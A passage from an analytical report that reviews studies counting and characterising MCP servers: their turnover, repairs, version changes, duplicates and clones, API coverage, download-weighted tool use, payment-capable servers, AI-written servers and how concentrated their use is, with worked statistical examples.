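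Some of the turnover is probably still real. The four scans found 640 distinct servers. The last two found 489 of them, so the other 151 appeared only in the first two, on 15 and 18 July. Those first two scans confirmed at most 212 different servers, so at least 71% of the servers they found were missing from both of Padilla's later scans. A scan that fails at random would be less likely to miss the same server twice.

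A server can also drop out of Padilla's count while staying online. If its operator adds a login between Tuesday and Friday, the server is counted as having disappeared. A server that moves to a new address counts as one loss and one arrival. Telling these cases apart would require trying each server several times on the same day and again some weeks later, and recording the exact reply each time.

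The meaning of a count depends on which explanation is right. Suppose developers start 100 short-lived servers a day and each runs for three days. About 300 are running at any moment, but a list that never drops an entry would hold 36,500 after a year. The list would greatly overstate what agents can currently reach whether its servers were short-lived or abandoned, but agents would still be connecting to a steady supply of new servers only if they were short-lived.

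The servers that gave the most powerful access were also less likely to disappear. Padilla gave the most severe rating to 41 of the 464 servers, mainly because they let anyone run commands on the host machine. Only nine of these (22%) were gone on the Friday, compared with 43% of the rest, so the total count fell by a larger percentage than the number of most severely rated servers. Padilla suggests that people rely on such servers for real work, which is plausible, though with 41 servers the difference could be partly chance.

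### Repairing servers until they run

The opposite approach is to try to repair servers that do not run. In *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 129,059 listings from eight directories, merged them into 56,053 distinct servers, and gave the code to an automated agent. The agent works out what each program needs and packages it all in a sealed environment called a container. If the build fails, the agent reads the error messages, changes the configuration and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. A server counts as alive only if its container runs and it then returns its tool list. By December 2025, 16,356 servers had passed.

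In July 2026 the same group reported a larger collection. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, had 64,611 unique servers, and more than 37,288 of them ran well enough for researchers to study their behaviour. That is 58%, up from 29% seven months earlier. (The paper also gives a total of 113,927 servers before merging duplicates. If the 37,288 included duplicates, the share would be 33%.)

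Much of the increase in working servers probably came from the later system, which also repairs faults that appear only once a program is running, rather than from the servers becoming twice as reliable. The collection grew by about 8,600 unique servers, while the number that ran grew by about 20,900. If the second collection includes the first, at least 12,000 of the newly working servers were already in the first.

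Afsar's 48.8% therefore describes what happens when someone installs a randomly chosen server and expects it to work, while MCPZoo's 58% describes how many servers could work after a determined effort. Afsar's figure is the better measure of what agents can reach today. But AI agents made the repairs in MCPZoo, so a capable agent with permission to install and edit software may be able to use some packages that are initially broken.

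### Changes under a fixed name

Developers can publish new versions of a server under the same name, so a server that runs may differ from the one a user approved last month. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that the descriptions, packages or remote addresses had changed for 4,547 of them (51.1%).

That is 21% of the whole registry, because the remaining servers had a single version and could not show a change. The most common and mildest change was a reworded description, which developers made at 3,242 servers. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters. Kraishan's comparison does not separate rewordings that reflect a new purpose from those that correct a spelling mistake.

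A more serious change for reach is that 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. An application that looks up the name will now send its requests, and any data in them, to the new host, and the protocol does not alert the user. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine, such as a developer changing hosting companies, but the registry's records would look the same if someone had taken over the developer's account and pointed the name at their own machine.

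Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, perhaps because developers notice mistakes once an entry is public.

#### How fast a list goes out of date

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* gives a useful check, because it followed all the servers in the registry and not only those with several versions. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed in some way. It is tempting to work out the effect over a month by compounding:

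$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

The measured share was 11.9%. The formula is wrong because the same servers change repeatedly, instead of each day's changes falling on servers at random. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, while three-quarters of the servers that the study followed for long enough never changed in its 89 days. Descriptions alone changed less often, with 3.3% changing within a month.

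So a copy of the registry stays mostly accurate for weeks as a record of what developers have written there. This does not mean it is accurate about what the servers do, because the registry does not record tool definitions.

#### Changes that the registry cannot show

A developer could register a server called "notes" with one tool, which reads a user's notes, and later add a second tool that deletes them. An agent connected to the server could then destroy data, but the registry entry would look the same because the server's name, description and address had not changed.

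Tools often change in actively maintained software. Liu and colleagues traced 515 npm servers through 9,273 published versions and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had changed (32.5%) or disappeared (22.1%) by the latest one. These servers averaged 18 versions, compared with just over three in the official registry, so the rate for an ordinary server is probably lower. A tool counted as changed may also have only a new description.

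Even small edits to a server's tools can affect what an agent can do. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise the tools of 123 working servers to imitate real updates, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both and may cope better. A count of connections would miss these declines, because the agents were still connected to the servers.

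A researcher can download the version of a local package listed in the registry and read its code. The operator of a remote server, however, can replace the program running at its address at any time without publishing a new version. A researcher can learn which tools the server offers only by connecting to it and requesting a list, and most of the remote servers that the Smithery study reached required a login to respond. Even after logging in, the researcher sees only the tools offered to that account on that day.

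## How many distinct systems the servers cover

An agent with 18 tools for sending mail through Gmail reaches no more mailboxes than an agent with one. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* found 18 such tools in public servers. Their developers wrote them in Python, Go, TypeScript and C#, so they can't all be copies of one program. The true number of Gmail-sending tools is probably higher, because the researchers classified only 953,172 of the 1,328,233 tools they extracted.

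Two entries in a list of servers can duplicate each other at five levels.

| What the two entries share | Example | Effect of merging them on a count of systems |
|---|---|---|
| A listing | Two directories show the same server | Loses nothing |
| A repository | Two entries with different names link to the same code | Loses a system if the repository holds several servers |
| Code | A developer copies a server and edits it | Loses a system if the edited copy leads to another service |
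| A tool description | Two tools describe themselves in the same words | Loses a system if they open different databases |
| An outside service | Two unrelated programs both send Gmail | Gives the number of distinct systems |

Only the shared service is directly relevant to what agents can reach. Researchers mostly measure the other four, because a program can compare links, code and text without identifying the service each server connects to.

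Merging listings by repository already removes most of them. The 368,754 valid listings that the same work gathered from 17 directories came from 124,267 repositories, about three listings for each. A year earlier, Guo and colleagues had found a ratio of 2.8. Some of the repetition occurs within a single directory. The Chinese site mcpmarket.cn supplied 134,905 valid listings, more than the whole collection has repositories, so over 10,000 of them must repeat a repository or point to code that the researchers could not retrieve.

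Merging servers by repository can also undercount the systems they cover. The Slack server that Anthropic released with the protocol shared a repository with servers for other services, so they would all be merged into one.

### Copied code

In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for copies among 7,508 MCP repositories, which came from three directories and contained 87,564 tools. They had already merged listings that linked to the same repository, so comparing links would not have caught any of the copies they found. They stripped comments and formatting from the code and compared every pair of repositories in two ways.

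Jaccard similarity treats each program as a set of tokens (words and symbols) and divides the number that both programs contain by the number that either contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

Two programs with 100 distinct tokens each, 80 of them shared, score 80/120, or 67%. Token order doesn't affect the score. The other measure, ssdeep, divides the code into pieces, computes a short fingerprint for each, and compares the sequences of fingerprints. It gives a high score when long stretches of code are unchanged, even if a developer has edited the parts in between.

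A high score can also come from a shared software library or a standard template, so the researchers inspected 20 pairs from each score band by hand. They called a pair a clone only if the programs shared substantial working logic.

| Similarity score | Pairs by Jaccard | Clones among 20 checked | Pairs by ssdeep | Clones among 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 758 | 12 | 517 | 17 |
| 60–80 | 9,054 | 6 | 2,194 | 9 |
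| 40–60 | 107,481 | 5 | 4,403 | 3 |
| 20–40 | 1,033,069 | 0 | 1,584 | 1 |
| 0–20 | 28,034,862 | 0 | 29,176,526 | 0 |

The top row shows the study's headline results. Of the pairs flagged as most similar, 60% were real clones for Jaccard and 85% for ssdeep. These percentages do not apply to MCP servers as a whole. The 758 Jaccard pairs involve 441 repositories, 5.9% of the collection, and the 517 ssdeep pairs involve 391, or 5.2%. Even if every flagged pair were a real clone, keeping one repository from each group of copies would shrink the count by less than 6%.

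The lower bands probably contain many more clones. In the 40–60 band of Jaccard scores, 5 of the 20 pairs checked were clones. At that rate, nearly 27,000 of the band's 107,481 pairs would be clones, though with such a small sample the 95% interval runs from about 12,000 to 50,000. Adding the two higher bands brings the estimate to around 30,000 clone pairs.

That still doesn't show how many servers are copies, because a small group of copies can form many pairs. If 245 repositories were all copies of one another, they would form 29,890 pairs but make up only 3% of the collection. The same number of pairs could also involve most of the 7,508 repositories. Kim and colleagues call cloning "pervasive and severe". Their data support a figure of up to 6% for near-identical copies but don't show how common looser copying is.

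The comparison also left out pairs of repositories by the same developer, since reusing one's own code is different from copying someone else's. Those pairs still matter when counting independent servers. Ten developers owned 194 of the repositories, which contained 27.6% of all the tools.

However, a cloned server may still extend what agents can reach. A developer who wants to connect an agent to a new ticketing service can copy a server for an old one, change the web address and adjust a few inputs. The two programs would share most of their logic but connect to different systems. The 18 Gmail tools, by contrast, all connect to the same system, and a search for copied code would miss most of that overlap.

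### Similar descriptions

Tool descriptions are easier to compare than code. *MCP-Flow* (2025), a project that collects servers to train agents, drops any server whose tool descriptions are identical to those of a server it has already kept.

Afsar searched for looser resemblance among the 2,766 tools offered by the 195 servers in the random draw that started. The method scores each pair of tools from 0 to 1 on how similar the words in their names and descriptions are, giving rare words more weight. At a threshold of 0.70, 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate, always on the same server. A single project often has a family of related tools, such as separate tools to list, fetch and create invoices.

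This seems to contradict the clone study, but the sample was too small to test it. A clone pair shows up only if the draw includes both members and both start. For any given pair on the list of 7,258 servers, the chance is

$$\frac{195}{7{,}258} \times \frac{194}{7{,}257} \approx 0.07\%$$

If near-identical clones were as common there as in the top band of Jaccard scores, the sample would contain about 0.3 such pairs on average, so finding none is the most likely result.

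The looser clones are harder to explain this way. At the rate suggested by the lower bands, the sample should have contained about 20 pairs, though they might all belong to a few large groups that the draw happened to miss. Afsar suggests that developers may copy a program and rewrite its descriptions, which a comparison of wording would not detect. They have a reason to do so, because when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, had language models choose among servers that did the same job, the models chose a server with well-written descriptions 72% of the time, against 20% by chance.

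Tool names are a poor guide to whether servers duplicate each other. Wang and colleagues flagged 73% of 10,831 servers for repeated tool names, but two tools called "search" may look through different systems. Even tools with identical descriptions can reach different systems. If two companies each run the same database server, the descriptions match exactly, but an agent connected to both can read both companies' data.

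### Grouping tools by what they do

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* comes closest to mapping the systems that the servers connect to. It used language models to sort the tools into finer and finer categories until the tools in each category could substitute for one another. This produced 58,915 categories, which the paper calls capabilities. In a check of 200 tools, 87% were in the right category, and 85% of the pairs drawn from the same category were interchangeable.

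By this measure, 98.5% of the classified tools have at least one alternative, and 74.1% have at least 20. Nearly a quarter of the capabilities still depend on a single tool, because most tools serve popular functions. Repetition also varies by field. Software development has about 17 tools per capability and mathematics about 39, so a thousand new mathematics tools would probably add fewer new functions than a thousand new software development tools.

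The number of capabilities is not a count of systems. Gmail alone accounts for several capabilities, since sending a message and searching a mailbox are different operations. All tools that run a user's query on a database count as one capability, although each installation may open a different database. The map also leaves out servers without public source code and the remote-only servers that make up about half of the official registry.

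### Servers that wrap an existing interface

Many servers connect agents to services that software could already reach. A web service often has a REST API, an interface through which programs send requests to fixed web addresses, one for each operation. An MCP server can be just a wrapper, a program that does little more than translate tool calls into those requests.

The finding that official servers expose a median of 19% of the available operations comes from Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*. They began with the 345 servers in Anthropic's official catalogue on 31 July 2025 and removed 66 that had no usable code. Of the remaining 279, they kept the 165 whose vendors publish a documented REST API, and then the 116 with at least ten stars on GitHub. Two researchers traced each tool through the code to the first outside service it contacts. They could do this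 for 114 servers:

- 87 servers (76.3%) used the vendor's REST API for every tool.
- 14 (12.3%) used it for some tools.
- 13 (11.4%) used other routes, such as a direct database connection.

The first two groups together make up the 89% that later papers cite. That figure covers only vendors that already had a documented API, because the researchers had removed the others beforehand. If all 165 servers followed the same pattern and none of the 114 removed at that step used a REST API, the share of the full 279 would be 52%.

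Of the 87 servers that relied entirely on a REST API, 80 were thin wrappers that passed requests through with only routine handling. The other seven did more, such as combining several requests in one tool.

Measuring how much of each API the tools cover required a machine-readable list of its operations, which existed for 42 of the servers. The researchers matched tools to operations by hand for ten servers and used GPT-4.1 for the rest. The 42 APIs had 6,966 operations, and 1,013 of them (14.5%) had a matching tool. The median coverage per API was 19%, which gives every API equal weight regardless of size. GPT-4.1 found 84% of the true matches on the servers matched by hand, so actual coverage is probably a little higher.

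Coverage is much lower for larger APIs. Median coverage is 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. GitHub's API has over 600 operations, while its official server had 51 tools. Developers also choose which operations to leave out. Across all 42 APIs, tools covered 19.4% of the operations that read data but only 6.6% of those that delete it.

A new wrapper therefore makes it easier to connect an agent to a system, but a programmer could already have made that connection. Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program that automatically turns an API's specification into a server. In their tests, 76% of the generated tools they sampled worked immediately, and 94.2% worked after automatic repairs to the specifications. The two public collections from which they drew most of their test cases held 3,784 valid specifications. Anyone could publish thousands of servers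 from such a collection, and the registry would grow even though no company had made a new service accessible to software.

### One server, thousands of applications

Mastouri and colleagues had to leave out two of their 116 servers, those of Make and Pipedream, because these servers generate tools from what each user has set up and so have no fixed set. Both companies run platforms that link many online applications, and Zapier and Composio offer comparable services. One registry entry for such a server, called an aggregator, may give access to more systems than hundreds of ordinary entries do.

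Suppose that the ordinary servers in a registry cover 2,000 systems and that an aggregator offers 3,000 applications, 1,500 of them already among the 2,000. The registry then covers

$$2{,}000 + 3{,}000 - 1{,}500 = 3{,}500$$

systems. The aggregator has added 1,500 systems and raised the count of servers by one. For a user who has connected it, the ordinary servers for the 1,500 shared systems add no new system, though they may allow more operations on the ones they cover.

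However, 3,000 is the number of applications advertised. A user who has linked four accounts can reach only four of them, so an analyst should record both the advertised and the linked number.

### Estimating what the lists leave out

Every list omits some servers. Biologists face a similar problem with fish in a lake and use a method called capture and recapture. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 80 fish they catch have marks, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population, which gives 400 fish. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the two catches and $m$ for the number in both, the estimate is

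$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two directories can take the place of the two catches. In September 2025, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, collected 1,207 repositories from the directory MCP Market and 905 from Awesome MCP Servers, a list kept by volunteers. They needed a pool of projects in which to study software faults and were not estimating a population, but their numbers are enough to try it. They found 236 repositories in both lists and so 1,876 different ones. The formula gives

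$$\hat{N} = \frac{1{,}207 \times 905}{236} \approx 4{,}630$$

The usual 95% interval runs from about 4,200 to 5,100, which looks precise.

It is also far too low. Guo and colleagues collected six directories in the same summer and found 8,060 different servers that passed their checks for a real project. MCP Market alone displayed 13,830 entries before any checks, more than ten times the 1,207 in the calculation.

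The formula assumes that being on one list makes a server no more likely to be on the other. In a population of 8,060, the two lists would then have shared about 136 repositories, but they shared 236. A well-known server tends to appear on every list, because its developer submits it widely and the people who compile lists have heard of it. Some directories probably also copy from others.

The error can be large. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 servers, 1,000 are well known and have a 60% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 9,000 have a 5% chance. Each list will hold about 1,050 servers, and about 383 will be on both. The formula then gives roughly 2,900, less than a third of the true number, because most of the servers on both lists are well known and provide little information about the other 9,000.

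The formula can also overestimate the total when two lists share few entries, as may happen with a directory for Chinese developers and one for English speakers. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of this dependence between lists. Adding more public lists won't reveal servers that companies keep private, because those servers have no chance of being listed. The formula also gives a number of repositories rather than systems. Estimating the number of systems would require two lists of systems, which means first working out which systems each server connects to.

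### From ten listings to six systems

The following hypothetical list is short enough to trace by hand.

| Listing | Code | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail Server, in directory one | Repository A | Gmail |
| Gmail Server, in directory two | Repository A | Gmail |
| Mail Helper | Repository A | Gmail |
| Quick Gmail | Repository B, copied from A | Gmail |
| Outlook Sender | Repository C, copied from A and edited | Outlook |
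| Gmail Tools | Repository D, own code, same description as A | Gmail |
| Post Room | Repository E, own code and wording | Gmail |
| Forecast | Repository F | A weather service |
| Team Hub | Repository G, an aggregator | Gmail, Slack and Trello |
| Query Runner | Repository H | The user's own database |

Merging the repeated listing leaves nine entries, and merging by repository leaves eight. Treating B and C as copies of A leaves six, and matching descriptions removes D, leaving five. The last column lists six systems: Gmail, Outlook, the weather service, Slack, Trello and the database.

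Counting systems from the five remaining entries would also give the wrong total, five instead of six, because Outlook was lost when C was merged with A. An analyst should therefore record which systems each server reaches before removing duplicates. For a few hundred servers, people can do this by following each tool to the address it contacts, as Mastouri and colleagues did.

Even then, the number of systems is not fixed for two of the entries. A user who has linked only Slack to Team Hub can reach five of the six systems, because Trello is unavailable but Gmail can still be reached through the other servers. If 50 companies install Query Runner, it connects to at least 50 databases, although each company's agent may reach only that company's databases.

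## Which tools are downloaded and called

Registries do not record whether anyone uses a server. Evidence of use includes package downloads, links to users' accounts and, on a few platforms, logs of tool calls. These are counts of different events, so a server can have a high count for one and zero for another.

| Signal | What adds one to the count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | A developer publishes an entry | Whether anyone uses the server |
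| GitHub star | A person bookmarks the repository | Everyone who uses the server without bookmarking it |
| Download | A machine fetches the package from a public repository | Remote servers, stored copies and private mirrors |
| Installation | Someone adds the server to an AI application | Whether an agent ever calls it |
| Connected account | A user links a login, such as a mailbox | Servers that need no login, and how often agents use the link |
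| Tool call | An agent sends a request to a tool | What the call did, and permissions that no agent has used yet |

Download counts are the easiest of these to obtain in bulk, because npm and PyPI, the main repository for Python software, publish figures for their packages. AI applications often start a local server with a short command that fetches the package if the machine has no copy of it. A developer who works on one laptop may therefore use a server daily for months but download it only once. A coding agent that gets a new virtual machine for every task fetches the package again each time. If a hypothetical company started 500 such machines a day, one server would be downloaded 15,000 times a month, even if no agent called it. Remote servers are used without being downloaded, so download counts would miss even one with a million users.

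### A sample of 177,436 tools

The most detailed data on downloads come from Stein's study of March 2026. Stein searched GitHub for repositories with at least one star and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, tags, description or README (the file that introduces a project), and added servers from Smithery's directory. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to read the documentation, remove entries that were not servers, and extract each tool's name and description.

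Stein identified tools from their developers' descriptions and did not run the servers to check whether the tools worked. Fewer than half of the local servers in Afsar's random sample started, so many of the 177,436 tools in Stein's sample may belong to software that does not run.

Stein dated each tool by the day its server was created and read each README only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers older than that and on 1 February 2026 for the rest. If a developer added a tool in September 2025 to a server from December 2024, the tool appears in the data nine months too early. This probably makes the reported growth, from 4,888 tools in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, too low. Servers that developers deleted before October 2025 are missing from the early months, which has the opposite effect.

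Stein measured use by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had this data, and they provided 42,498 of the tools. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and totaled 78 million over the 16 months.

#### How the model sorted the tools

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled every tool by its direct effect. A perception tool reads data, a reasoning tool plans or calculates, and an action tool changes an outside system. Each server got a label for generality, which all its tools inherited. A server for one company's interface is narrow-purpose, while one that provides a browser or a command line is general-purpose because it gives access to an unbounded range of systems.

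The model assigned each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes 18,796 tasks. That list is too long for a model to read at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad domains, then one of about 33 groups within it, and then one of about 47 tasks in that group.

People with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 tools or servers. They assigned their own labels without seeing the model's. This is a stricter check than asking them whether the model's label looks acceptable.

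| Label | People | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, perception or reasoning | 14 | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad task domain | 14 | 78% | 0.32 |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | 6 | 72% | 0.3 |
| Ability to make payments | 6 | 83% | 0.42 |

Kappa measures how far the people agreed with one another beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the share of cases in which they agreed, and $P_e$ is the share expected if they had labelled at random in the same proportions. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to actual agreement of 65%. The action label is therefore fairly reliable, but the generality label is not, because trained people reading the same descriptions often disagreed about what counts as general-purpose.

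### Shares of tools and shares of downloads

Weighting the tools by downloads gives a very different picture from counting them:

| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| For software and IT work | 67% | 94% |
| For business, finance and customer service | 18% | 4% |

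The typical published tool reads data from one service, while the typical downloaded one can change something. Nearly half of downloads go to tools that give access to unbounded environments such as the web.

Action tools and general-purpose tools overlap heavily. Stein reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action tools, which makes it possible to work out how much of the action share they supply:

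$$0.454 \times 0.94 \approx 0.427, \qquad \frac{0.427}{0.648} \approx 66\%$$

About two-thirds of action-tool downloads were thus for browsers, command lines and similar software. Among narrow-purpose tools, action tools made up about 40% of downloads, not far above their 36% share of all tools. Most of the gap between action tools' 36% share of tools and their 65% share of downloads comes from a small class of servers, and a list of tools can't show what an agent can reach through them.

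#### Two reasons for caution

The left-hand column covers all 177,436 tools, and the right-hand column covers only the quarter of them that have download data. If developers who publish on npm and PyPI write more action tools, part of the gap would not reflect what people choose to install. Stein's server counts allow a rough check. Servers with at least one action tool make up 58% of the whole sample (11,174 of 19,388) and 64% of those with download data (2,467 of 3,854). This difference is too small to explain much of the gap.

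The weighting is harder to check. Package repositories count downloads per server, and Stein treats one download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server with 20 action tools and five reading tools has 100 downloads, and a search server with a single reading tool has 900. Action tools would then account for 2,000 of 3,400 tool downloads, or 59%, although nine out of ten server downloads were of a server that can only read. Stein gives both weightings only for subject matter, where the distortion is modest. Software work makes up 90% of server downloads and 94% of tool downloads.

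#### A change that the server count did not show

Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% (the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study gives the starting figure as 24%). General-purpose servers' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, while their share of all published servers stayed close to 21%.

Developers were adding narrow and general-purpose servers at about the same rate, but downloads were shifting toward the general-purpose ones. An analyst who tracked only published servers would have seen a stable mix and missed this shift. Counting tools instead of servers would have given general-purpose servers even less weight, because the published shares imply that they average about six tools each, compared with about ten for narrow-purpose servers.

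The 21% may be too high. Stein's instructions to the model include a worked example in which a server with almost no documentation gets the general-purpose label. Poorly documented servers probably have few downloads, so labeling them general-purpose would inflate the share of servers more than the share of downloads.

The trend is a poor basis for forecasting. Stein's fitted curve levels off when general-purpose servers reach 55% of downloads, but the 95% interval for that limit runs from 50% to 100%.

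### Who downloads the packages

Registered companies publish the official servers, such as Microsoft's server for Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. These servers account for 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The share of their downloads that went to action tools rose from 21% to 71%. Someone monitoring these tools with little time would learn more by reading the official ones closely than by collecting another 100,000 unofficial ones.

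These downloads come mostly from people and machines that write software. Stein set the results beside usage data from several AI companies, and computing occupations made up a much larger share of MCP downloads than of any other record:

| Record of use | Share for computing and mathematical occupations |
|---|---|
| Downloads of public MCP tools | 92% |
| Tokens (units of text) on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models | 58% |
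| Requests to Anthropic's programming interface | 52% |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | 36% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30% |

The rows cover different periods and units, but that alone cannot explain such large differences. Programmers install packages by hand and run agents in disposable machines, while an accountant who switches on a connector downloads nothing. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones run in routine production.

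Users' locations are uncertain for a similar reason. About half of the downloads with a known country came from the United States, but the data cover only 528 servers on PyPI, and the country is inferred from the IP address of the machine that fetched the package. If a programmer in Nairobi downloads a package to a rented virtual machine in Virginia, the download is counted as American.

### Stakes and payments

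Stein also estimated how much harm the action tools could do by matching them to occupations and giving each tool its occupation's O*NET score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how strongly workers say their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances.

Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Some high-stakes tools also exist, including servers for managing medication, filing taxes, steering drones and drafting legal documents. Tools for high-stakes occupations usually supported the less serious tasks. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

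Each tool's stakes score comes from the occupation it is matched to, not from the operation it performs. A tool that an agent uses to delete a company's live database therefore counts as medium-stakes, because database work is matched to systems administrators. Matching a tool to an occupation is also less reliable than matching it to one of the 12 broad domains, because the model had to pick a specific task, and two language models agreed on the task less than 70% of the time. A curve that predicts the number of action tools from an occupation's score explains only about 3% of the variation. The permissions a tool has under a given login are a better guide to the stakes, but public documentation does not record them.

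Finance is the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes jobs than the overall pattern predicts. Stein worked with the Bank of England on this part and graded servers by how far they let an agent go with money:

- reading invoices or payment histories
- creating a payment request or link that someone else must act on
- paying through a company such as Stripe or PayPal
- paying directly, as with a cryptocurrency wallet

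The number of servers able to make payments grew by a factor of 34, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These servers are concentrated in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. The total number of public tools grew by a factor of 36 over the same months, so payment servers did not become a larger part of the total.

It is also unclear whether the popular finance servers move money. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) sorted 2,874 servers by subject and by GitHub stars. The most popular servers in nearly every category could read and write, but read-only access was common in finance and database search. Those data are from September 2025 and may be out of date, but together with the 4% of downloads that go to business and finance, they suggest that developers publish many payment tools and use few of them.

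Payment servers give early warning of new agent capabilities. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, an official one followed in April, and Coinbase announced its agent wallet on its website in mid-2025. Surveys of financial firms had not yet recorded such wallets when Stein wrote.

### Servers that AI wrote

Publishing a server used to require a programmer's time, which somewhat limited how many appeared. Stein looked for signs that an AI coding agent had helped write each one: a line naming the agent as co-author of a change, a configuration file for a coding agent, a bot account, or a mention of an AI tool in the project's history. Counting only signs from each project's first month, Stein found such help in 28% of the servers and 36% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

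Some of that rise may reflect the spread of coding agents that sign their work automatically. The true share is probably higher than the measured one, because code copied from a chat window leaves no trace. Stein ran a commercial AI-text detector on the README files of 197 projects, and it flagged 85. The search for signs of coding agents had found only 24 of those 85. But the two methods measure slightly different things, since a programmer can write the code and have an AI write only the README.

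An agent can write and publish a server in minutes whether or not anyone wants it, which makes the number of servers a weaker sign of demand. It can also write a tool for a single task and never publish it. Stein expects monitoring of public tools to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

### How few servers carry the use

Two measures summarise how unevenly people use servers. The top-*k* share is the part of all downloads (or connections, or calls) that goes to the *k* most-used servers. The effective number of servers takes the whole distribution into account. If $p_i$ is the share of server *i*, then

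$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number of servers is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If four servers each have 25% of use, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9, so use is as concentrated as it would be with about two equal servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* reports an index of 0.736 for the hosting of remote servers, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.4 networks.

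#### A worked example

Smithery's *MCP Servers* shows a number of connections for each server in its directory. The first page of the list has 21 servers with 488,027 connections between them. The prediction market Polymarket has the most (74,994), ahead of the web search service Exa (57,173), Google Sheets (50,498), the search service Linkup (37,280) and Gmail (36,576). These five hold 52.6% of the page's total. The effective number is

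$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{488{,}027^2}{74{,}994^2 + 57{,}173^2 + \dots + 6{,}315^2} \approx 12.9$$

so the 21 servers are about as concentrated as 13 equal ones.

The full list has 1,913 servers, and including the other 1,892 would lower every share. If each of those had 100 connections, the effective number would rise from 13 to 25, while the plain count would rise from 21 to 1,913. The effective number's main advantage over a plain count is that adding many nearly unused servers changes it much less.

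The effective number does not correct for duplicates. Three of the 21 servers search academic papers, two of them under almost the same name. If they were merged, they would have 62,960 connections and rank second, and the effective number would fall to 11.3. The measure also does not account for what a server lets an agent reach, so a browser and a weather forecast with equal use contribute equally.

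#### Published figures on concentration

For npm packages, Stein found that 13 servers, the top 1%, had 79.3% of all downloads. On PyPI, the top 13 had 42.9%. Without the full list nobody can calculate the effective number, but a top-*k* share of *s* sets a ceiling on it. The sum of squares is smallest when the top *k* servers are all equal and the rest are negligible, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{k}{s^2}, \qquad \frac{13}{0.793^2} \approx 21, \qquad \frac{13}{0.429^2} \approx 71$$

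More than a thousand npm servers therefore amount to at most 21 equally downloaded ones, and those on PyPI to at most 71.

GitHub stars are similarly concentrated. In O'Reilly's data, ten servers held 45.7% of the stars and the top tenth held 88.3%. O'Reilly acknowledges that stars can mislead, because people give them to projects they admire but may never run. Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a widely used Python framework for building servers, drew a similar conclusion from his company's customers. He told Orosz and Nilsson (2025), in *Building MCP servers in the real world*, that perhaps ten public servers are heavily used and that a "massive long tail" has almost no users. He said most activity is on private servers inside companies, which public data leave out.

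Labelling errors matter more because downloads are concentrated in a few servers. Stein points out that the download shares could shift by several percentage points if the model misclassified one of the 13 leading npm servers. A person can catch such errors by checking a few dozen servers by hand, which takes a day. O'Reilly checked the 50 servers with the most stars this way, which covered about 70% of the total.

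### Tool calls on one platform

Smithery passes requests on to the servers it hosts, so it can log individual tool calls, and it publishes totals for each server. The usage figures differ widely for Context7, a server that gives coding agents up-to-date software documentation. Smithery's *Context7* (2025) reports 6,258 tool calls, but a total of 283,334 under usage by client application. The directory shows 13,391 connections for the same server.

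If the first two numbers covered the same period, there would be 45 units of client usage for every call. That could happen if usage means sessions, since many applications contact all their servers at startup, even if the user never asks a question that needs one. The totals may also cover different periods, because Smithery gives a 30-day window for uptime and speed but none for calls or usage. The ratio also varies between servers. Smithery's *MCPpedia* (2026), the page for a server that searches a catalogue of other servers, lists 1,602 calls and client usage of 684.

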